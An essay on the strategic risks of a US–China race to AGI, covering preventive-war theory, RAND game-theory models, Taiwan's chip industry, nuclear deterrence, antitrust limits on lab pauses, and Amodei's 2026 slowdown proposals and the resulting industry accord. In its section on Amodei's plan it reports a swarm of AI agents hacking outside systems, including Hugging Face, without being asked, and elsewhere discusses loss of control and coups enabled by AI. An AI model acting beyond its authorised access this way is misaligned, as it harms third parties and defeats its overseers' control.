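Striking first may also bring an advantage. A state may attack preventively, because it fears a rival's future strength, or pre-emptively, because it thinks the rival is about to attack. Fearon compares the pre-emptive case to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who cannot trust each other not to shoot them in the back. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 30% chance if it strikes second. No peaceful division is then stable unless the combined damage from war to both sides is at least 40% of the value of what they are fighting over.

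Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to start a war by itself. Even in July 1914, leaders began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis. But the worry leaves less room for compromise when something else has gone wrong. *Against racing to AGI* describes how AI might have this effect. If AI made nuclear weapons easier to find, their owners would move closer to hair-trigger alert and have to take seriously even ambiguous signs of an attack. They would also have less time to use emergency hotlines.

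Finally, Powell shows that a ruling faction might choose a war that is bad for its country if winning would help it stay in power. With AI, that motive could also discourage war, since a leader who lost to a nuclear power might be removed from office or killed.

### How likely is a preventive attack over AGI?

Burdette and Demelash applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, came to the same conclusions.

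Their framework has four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes from the revised version:

- **The expected shift in power.** The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect this to happen quickly and the first country's advantage to last. In the model above, such leaders expect a low p′, and expect it soon.
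- **How well preventive action would work.** An attacker would have to know where the important computers were and stop the rival from continuing elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could do this. Missiles could destroy data centres, but a copy of a trained model might survive on other machines.
- **How much preventive action would cost.** This includes retaliation. A cyberattack might cost little if it stayed secret, whereas bombing data centres in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power's homeland.
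- **Whether conflict seems inevitable anyway.** If a government expects its rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger, it has less to lose by fighting now. If it expects to be able to live with a stronger rival, it has little reason to attack.

An attack becomes attractive only when a state both fears what a stronger rival would do and thinks that using force to prevent it would be worth the losses. A government might hold only one of these beliefs. For example, it might be terrified of AGI but see no way to halt the other country's programme, or have a workable plan of attack but doubt that AGI will change much.

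The finding about monopolies is surprising because people usually worry that the country behind in the race will attack the leader. There are at least two plausible reasons to expect the leader to attack instead. A country that went to war before anyone had AGI would be acting on a forecast, while a country that already had AGI would know much more about what the technology could do and might have gained a military advantage that made an attack easier. The country with AGI would also be the declining state in Powell's sense, since its lead would disappear once its rival caught up. If this is right, a country that wins the race should worry about its own temptation to attack as well as its rival's.

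Other writers think war is more likely. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of a wide range of opinion and *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and others, at the high end. The LessWrong essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and infers a significant risk of war beforehand. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumption used to justify a race, that superintelligence would be decisive, also implies that racing would raise the risk of a great-power war.

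Much of the disagreement is therefore about what leaders will come to believe. Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments, since convincing officials that AGI will transform the balance of power may prepare them for it but also make an attack more likely.

### Preventive wars that states fought or avoided

The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". In 1914, German generals feared that Russia would be too strong to defeat once it finished rearming in about 1917. Historians still argue about how much this fear mattered compared with Germany's other aims, so Taylor's claim is probably too sweeping. But the problem was familiar in European politics. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a survey released by the Pentagon, explains that a balance of power normally discourages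 war because outsiders help the losing side. When one state grows too large by natural means, the same logic can justify a preventive war against it.

The closest parallel to an AGI monopoly is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. According to *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured striking the Soviet Union before it could build nuclear weapons. Russell's main proposal, however, was to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. American leaders decided against an attack because the losses would have been so high.

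The idea persisted after the monopoly ended. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Dwight Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". Eisenhower seems to have thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely would lead to war or some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this as a separate reason for war, since a state may attack to escape the cost of an endless arms race even if it expects deterrence to work. An expensive AI race could tempt states to attack for the same reason.

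In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. American fears about what a nuclear-armed China would do proved exaggerated, and President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

States have been more willing to attack weaker countries. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. The 1981 raid seems to have pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret programme. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop weapons programmes that, as it turned out, no longer existed.

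These cases support Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for the United States and China, because leaders usually held back when the target was a major power. But the war over Iraq's supposed weapons shows that a government can fight to prevent a shift in power that was not coming, and AI programmes may be harder to assess from outside than nuclear ones.

### Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. China claims the island, and the United States arms it without promising to defend it. The two countries could therefore fight over Taiwan even without AI, but AI gives each another reason to care who controls the island.

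Taiwan gives China a way to slow American AI without attacking the United States itself. A blockade could stop chip exports, and missiles could wreck the chip factories. American export controls already keep many of the best chips from Chinese developers, so China would lose fewer of them than the United States would. China would still lose a great deal, because it buys many other Taiwanese chips and depends heavily on trade by sea.

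An attack on the supply of chips would also take effect slowly. American companies would keep the chips they already had, so the United States would not lose its existing lead in computing power. A blockade would mainly reduce how much the Americans could add in later years. It therefore makes most sense as a preventive measure if the decisive moment is still some years away. If China expected an intelligence explosion within months, closing the factories would probably be too late to stop it.

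The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is moving some advanced production to Arizona, and the timing could create a commitment problem of its own. As more production moves, the United States depends less on Taiwan and China has less to gain from cutting the island off. That should make a later attack less tempting, but it also gives Chinese leaders who want to use this leverage a reason to act before it disappears.

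Taiwan is also a case where a concession could change the balance of power. Powell's example is Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938, when giving Germany territory also made it stronger in the next dispute. If China took Taiwan with the island's chip factories working, China's position in AI might improve abruptly, and the United States would have more reason to resist than if only territory were at stake. But an invasion could easily damage the factories, and they need foreign equipment, materials and maintenance. China would be much more likely to manage to deny others the chips than to make them itself.

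### Why nuclear weapons might prevent such a war, and why they might not

The best reason to doubt that AI will cause a war between the United States and China is that both have nuclear weapons. In the version of Powell's model where war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, a declining state attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the total, the chance has to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, the chance would have to fall by more than 100 points, which is impossible. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than half of what the two countries value.

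This argument assumes that war will cost the rising state as much after the shift as it would today. The fear is that AI will lower that cost, because a state that could disarm its rival would lose little by fighting. In the earlier example, suppose p′ is 0.05 and a war today would cost each side 3, which makes war worth 2 to the declining state. If the cost stays the same, waiting is worth up to 4.15, so there is peace. But if the rising state's cost will fall to zero next year, waiting is worth at most 1.45, and the declining state is better off attacking now. It is doubtful that AI could remove a nuclear deterrent, but the declining state has this reason to attack even if it only believes that AI will.

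Even then, the declining state gains by attacking only if its losses from war today would be small enough. If each side would lose 5, attacking is worth nothing to the declining state, which is less than the 1.45 it gets by waiting. A leader who was certain that an attack would bring full nuclear retaliation would therefore almost always prefer to wait.

Leaders rarely face that certainty, however. They choose steps that carry some risk of nuclear war, as Rendall and colleagues point out in the case of the Cuban missile crisis. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval quarantine, and later put the odds that the Soviet Union would have gone to war at between one in three and even. A state that would never choose a certain nuclear war might therefore still accept a serious risk of one. Suppose it could stop its rival's AI programme and keep half of the total, worth 5, by taking a step that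 might lead to nuclear war. If it values nuclear war at minus 10 and waiting at 1.45, it should accept a risk of up to about 24%. These values are invented, and a government that thought nuclear war much worse would accept much less risk.

The risky step would also have to work. Kennedy's quarantine could turn back ships carrying weapons to Cuba, but a government trying to halt an AI programme might not know which data centres mattered or whether the programme had already moved.

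## Why rivals keep racing when both would gain from slowing down

The United States and China would have less reason to take such risks if both developed AI more slowly. Each might prefer that but still keep racing, because a country that slowed down alone could fall behind for good. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when two rivals get stuck in this position and what might let them both slow down.

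Suppose two countries can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains much on the other, and each gets 2. *Against racing to AGI* uses these payoffs to represent the view of people who want to race.

The values don't include the risk of a disaster. Developers in a hurry test their systems less, and a disaster could spread beyond the country that caused it. So suppose that each country that races lowers both countries' values by k. A country that races alone then gets 4 − k and its rival gets −k, while two racing countries get 2 − 2k each.

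If the other country slows down, racing yields 4 − k and slowing down yields 3, so racing is better only when k is below 1. If the other country races, racing yields 2 − 2k and slowing down yields −k, so racing is better only when k is below 2. The table shows what one country gets at three values of k.

| Shared cost of each racer (k) | Both slow down | It races alone | It slows down alone | Both race | Best choice |
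|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Do the same as the rival |
| 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −3 | Slow down, whatever the rival does |

When k is below 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. Promises don't help, because each country gains by breaking its promise even if it is sure the other will keep its own. The way out is to enforce the agreement with a penalty that makes racing unprofitable. With k at 0.5, a penalty of more than 0.5 removes the incentive to race while the rival is slowing down. Making a country slow down while its rival races would take a penalty of more than 1.5.

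When k is between 1 and 2, each country wants to slow down if its rival does and race if its rival races. Before slowing down, each therefore needs assurance, which is good reason to believe that the other is holding back. A country should slow down if it thinks its rival's chance of doing so is above 2 − k. The countries need less trust in each other as the race becomes more dangerous, since this threshold falls from 50% when k is 1.5 to 10% when k is 1.9.

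When k is above 2, a race can start only by mistake. Two governments that thought k was 0.5 when it was really 2.5 would each expect a payoff of 1 but get −3. They lack information about the danger. A private laboratory could supply some of that information, but it could not punish a foreign government or admit inspectors to its own country's military sites.

If safety research reduces k from 1.5 to 0.5, two countries that were racing anyway each raise their payoff from −1 to 1. But two countries that were both slowing down now have a reason to race, and if they do, each one's payoff falls from 3 to 1. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share what they learn about AI safety, as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing is clearly sensible if the countries will race regardless, but if they have agreed to slow down,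 safer technology could put more strain on the agreement.

### Two models from RAND

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyzes a similar game in which two countries compete to develop AGI first. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country will develop AGI and gain A, while the other gains a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

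Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. The extra chance of being first is then worth 2. If c is 1, both countries accelerate. If c is 3, each is willing to keep to the baseline as long as it expects the other to do the same.

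In this model, a country never gains by holding back while its rival accelerates, however large c is, because the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The model therefore rules out the case in which a country slows down whatever its rival does. Whether it should rule this out depends on the kind of danger. If two reckless programmes each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19%, so the second programme would add almost as much risk as the first. If only the winner's system could do serious harm, the second programme might add very little. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the results could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

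In another version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. In the example where c is 1, if the countries earn the same from ordinary AI at either pace, cheating is worth 7 to a country if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it doesn't, because both countries will race from then on. Cooperation is worth 6, so the threat works only if AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in any one round.

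A round is, in effect, the time it takes to notice that a rival has sped up and respond. Two countries might be able to cooperate while AGI seems distant but not as it comes closer, even if nothing else changes. They could make up for this by detecting cheating sooner. Cooperation is also easier to sustain if steady development benefits both countries more in the meantime than racing does.

The model simplifies the situation in ways that matter for the United States and China. In the model, both countries have the same information, see the same dangers and have equal chances of winning if they choose the same pace. Their governments also decide how fast their companies work. If one government thought the danger was small, it would race regardless, and a more worried government that expected this might race too. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be focusing on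 developing the most advanced models and China on getting models into wide use. If so, the two may be competing for somewhat different prizes.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds weapons that could suddenly upset the military balance, as well as repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes cumulative dangers, such as misuse of AI or the spread of dangerous systems.

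Repeated dealings can therefore help in one RAND model and do harm in the other. This may be because the countries in Root's model can attack each other's work, so repeated dealings give them more chances to do damage as well as to reward good behaviour. In both models, the prospect of a shared catastrophe makes cooperation easier. We can't use the models to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is, but their results depend heavily on that likelihood.

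### How a race could defeat its own purpose

People who want the United States to race usually think that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants this for the sake of argument, and also grants that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care most about their own survival. It argues that, under these assumptions, racing is a terrible idea.

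The first problem is that a rival that understood the stakes might launch a preventive attack on the American project. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might keep its project secret, but its data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win the race, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety. Without good security, spies could steal the American models and erase the lead, but good security would give the rival more reason to attack.

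Even if the United States gets through the race without a war, it still has to keep control of the AI it builds. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how hard that would be in general. They argue that a decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve so quickly that no rival could keep up, which would leave researchers very little time to work out how to control it. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would also do more harm than losing control of a weaker one.

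Even an AI system that obeyed its owners could endanger the liberal democracy it was built to protect. A company, project leader or part of the security services that controlled it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, like the case in the first table where each country does the same as its rival. In their illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth so much more than the other outcomes. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50%.

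Katzke and Futerman also describe a situation in which a state would build superintelligence despite the danger. The state thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance of China building it if it doesn't. If the state considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. It would hold back only if its estimate for China fell below 10%.

The argument is persuasive against people who accept both of its assumptions. It is less persuasive against someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage, because that person can support fast development without expecting a rival to risk war over it. A leader who expects to control the superintelligence may also find concentrated power attractive.

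Rendall and colleagues share the worries about war and loss of control, but their third worry is that the United States might lose the race. At most one country can win, and by starting a race Washington could bring about the Chinese victory it fears. On loss of control, they cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also point out that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everybody. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%.

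Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that such systems can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true but point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI before the next arrives. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails.

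Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma by revising the original values of 3, 4, 0 and 2. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. They raise the value of mutual slowing from 3 to 5 because cooperation could bring additional benefits. The first change alone leaves a prisoner's dilemma. The third is enough to end it, because a country whose rival slows down would get 5 by slowing down too and at most 4 by racing. The case against racing therefore depends most on whether cooperation would bring those additional benefits. A government that doubted this, and still believed in a decisive advantage, would have reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

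### The case for going faster

Many supporters of racing think the worst outcome is China developing AGI first. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. *Against racing to AGI* reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

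The first table can represent this fear if the value of falling behind is −5 instead of 0. With k at 1.5, a country that slows down alone then gets −6.5. A country should now slow down only if it is more than about 92% sure that its rival will too, up from 50%. But if its rival is certain to slow down, it still does better to slow down than to race. So fear of an authoritarian victory is a reason to demand much stronger assurance before slowing down, and a very good reason not to slow down alone, but it doesn't show that an agreement would be worse than a race.

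Aschenbrenner also thought a lead could make AI safer, because the leading country could use part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. That country would have to recognise the moment and stop. The average lead is now about seven months, so it could pause for that long at most before a rival that kept going caught up. Rendall and colleagues doubt the Trump administration would use a lead this way, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intended. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

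Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in her RAND volume with colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own protection can frighten its neighbours into arming too, especially if they can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Kreps blames such uncertainty for the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, and thinks a shorter period of uncertainty about AI would leave less time for similar mistakes.

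AGI might also make later crises easier to manage. Kreps imagines governments using it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side. Rivals could each build their own system rather than share one, and agree on common ways of testing the systems and presenting the results. Even partly similar forecasts might keep a government from acting when it had misjudged the effect on its rival.

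Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can see roughly how much computing power others are using and how well their models perform. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If AGI is likely within a decade, as many people now expect, the uncertain period will be fairly short even without extra acceleration. Transparency is the harder condition to meet, because a country that thinks it is close to a decisive lead has a strong reason to hide its progress. Kreps concedes that a state could be at a disadvantage if it opened up while its rival stayed secretive. Clarity also doesn't always prevent war, as Britain's decision to fight in 1939 suggests.

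In another chapter of the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed is itself the problem. In 2025, outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage attributes part of the change to better testing methods and part to competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had policies letting them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies in one country put this pressure on each other, so it could continue even if Washington and Beijing both decided not to race.

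### Whether the United States and China are racing

American leaders talk as if there were a race. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

*Against racing to AGI* sets a stricter test, by which a country is racing if it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI first. Such a country would avoid rules that slowed its own developers and try to hold back its competitors. By this standard, American export controls look like part of a race. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and in 2023 President Joe Biden ordered a ban on some American technology investment there.

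The American government, however, has repeatedly loosened export controls, allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and encouraged developers to release models that anyone can download. A government convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world probably wouldn't have done these things, unless it thought that selling the chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Rendall and colleagues also see much less secrecy around AI than there was in the nuclear arms race.

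The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is weaker still. The Chinese government promised more support for AI in March 2025, but a country can invest heavily in a useful technology without expecting it to bring world domination. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found no support for the claim of such a race in China's public rhetoric, investment or concentration of resources. He concluded that the story was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of them work in the technology industry, which benefits if politicians think regulation would let China win.

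Public evidence can't rule out a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues limit their conclusion to how China talks and behaves in public. Attitudes may also be changing. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. If China is not racing now, American officials who insist that it is could persuade Beijing that it has to start.

Both sides could find support for their view in the 2026 dispute over distillation. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models' abilities on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation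 as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation shows that Chinese companies want to keep up. It is less useful for getting ahead, because a company that learns from a competitor's model needs the competitor to build it first. Distillation also makes winning less valuable. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, if copying raises the second country's benefit from 2 to 6, the gain from accelerating falls from 2 to 1, so a much smaller shared danger is enough to make mutual restraint possible. A successful American crackdown would push that gain back up. But if copying continues and American officials take it as proof that China means to overtake, they may decide to race harder anyway.

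## What only governments can do, and what AI companies have tried

The game-theory models treat each country as one decision-maker that chooses how fast to develop AI. In the United States, however, private companies make that choice, and in September 2026 the heads of several of them said that AI development should slow down. If they could end the tension with China that way, premise (5) would be false.

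Most of the off-ramps under discussion would need several of the six powers in this table.

| Power | What a government can do | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Making treaties | Sign, ratify and carry out an agreement | Suggest terms and pass on messages |
| Deciding on force | Order an attack or rule one out | Refuse to supply its own technology |
| Collecting intelligence on rivals | Use spies, satellites and intercepted signals | Report what it sees on its own systems |
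| Binding every domestic developer | Pass a law and punish those who break it | Limit itself and urge others to follow |
| Admitting foreign inspectors | Open any site, including military ones | Open its own sites, if the government allows it |
| Promising how the military will use AI | Give orders to the armed forces | Put conditions in its contracts |

States have the clearest monopoly over treaties and force. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for a citizen to negotiate without authority with a foreign government over a dispute with the United States, though no court has convicted anyone under it. Unofficial messengers can still be useful, as John Scali was in 1962, but they cannot make promises on a government's behalf.

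Companies have a larger share of the other powers. They may learn before their government that foreign hackers are misusing or copying their models, but they are unlikely to discover a secret project inside a rival country's military. They also run the laboratories that foreign inspectors would want to see. A developer could invite inspectors in, but it might need a licence, because American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. Even if they saw all of OpenAI and Google, inspectors would not know whether the Pentagon had its own project.

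### Agreements between competitors

In principle, American developers could bind one another by contract. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why their lawyers might advise against it. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they normally treat an agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. A joint pause in developing and releasing models could look like such an agreement.

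Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but no company can be confident that the others will stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. A formal agreement would be more credible, but the commitments, checks and penalties that made it credible would also be evidence of an illegal arrangement.

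Companies accused of breaking antitrust law cannot count on a safety defence. When an association of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, it argued that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the dangers of AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on third parties. But a company that lost could owe triple damages, and individual states could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

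American law creates this obstacle, so Congress could remove it. An exemption would let willing companies coordinate, but it would not compel the others to join, and a company that stayed out might gain customers. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring frontier developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Even under such a law, Chinese developers could continue.

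### Why a company's promise does not reassure a rival

China has reason to worry about what the American government would do with very capable AI, and a company cannot make promises on that government's behalf. A foreign state may not even see the company as separate from that government. According to research on AlphaGo that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind as an extension of American power, even though it was based in London. A developer that works for the Pentagon would probably look much more like part of the American state.

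The finding is about military researchers, who may have had reasons to exaggerate a foreign threat. China's leaders could see things differently, but they would have some grounds for the same view. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government could buy important capabilities from companies that remained independent, or become more closely involved with them later. A rival might believe it had done so even if it had done neither.

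A company can put conditions on what it sells, but they may not hold. The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in Iran even after its dispute with Anthropic. A Chinese official would have little reason to rely on an American developer's terms of use.

Anthropic does not present itself as neutral, either. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on the company's behalf that AI companies have "a responsibility to put America's national security first". Anthropic also refuses to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms. In a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, it wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". This may be a reasonable position for an American company, but it makes Anthropic a poor guarantor of China's security.

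### Amodei's September plan

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has nevertheless made the most prominent attempt by a developer to slow the race. In June, he asked for the government to have the power to stop dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) set out a broader plan on 12 September.

Amodei gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it could produce an intelligence explosion. The second reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The damage was small, but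 Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, behaving just as badly, could take over the whole internet.

The plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would give outside experts, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and would report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other developers.
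2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could check compliance.

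Amodei wanted developers to keep training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if used well. But even one year is longer than the average American lead of seven months, so China would have to slow down too unless tighter export controls widened that lead.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most feasible agreement with China was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Shared testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

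### How Washington, Beijing and the industry responded

Other developers quickly agreed. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was considering slowing down. It had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea", promised that OpenAI would have them, and said the company could work on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

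The two governments were much less receptive. Trump played down the calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying the United States was ahead of China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei's other requests are part of the reason. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

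The episode fits premise (5), but it is not a clean test, because China might have been friendlier to a proposal for joint restraint that did not come with a request to preserve the American lead. Even then, Amodei could only have recommended that the United States relax its export controls.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay appeared, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up under it:

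- **Internal controls.** A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It looks for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
- **An internal checking team.** Its staff confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company also assesses the controls.
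- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone involved and oversee the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text creates no legal requirements, though it leaves open turning the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

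The Accord suggests that a norm can spread quickly from one company to a whole industry, though it may weaken as it spreads. Anthropic had promised evaluators the same access as an employee, while the other signatories promised an outside assessment, which could be much less intrusive. The four layers also don't limit how fast a company may develop AI or how the armed forces may use it, so they give China little reassurance even if every company complies.

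Much also depends on whether executives listen to their own staff. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### What Amodei asked for in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still thought that stopping the development of AI altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

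Amodei made two further demands that would make the law stricter for Anthropic as well as for its competitors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting individual states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. He also wanted AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed every federal rule. On China, he backed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

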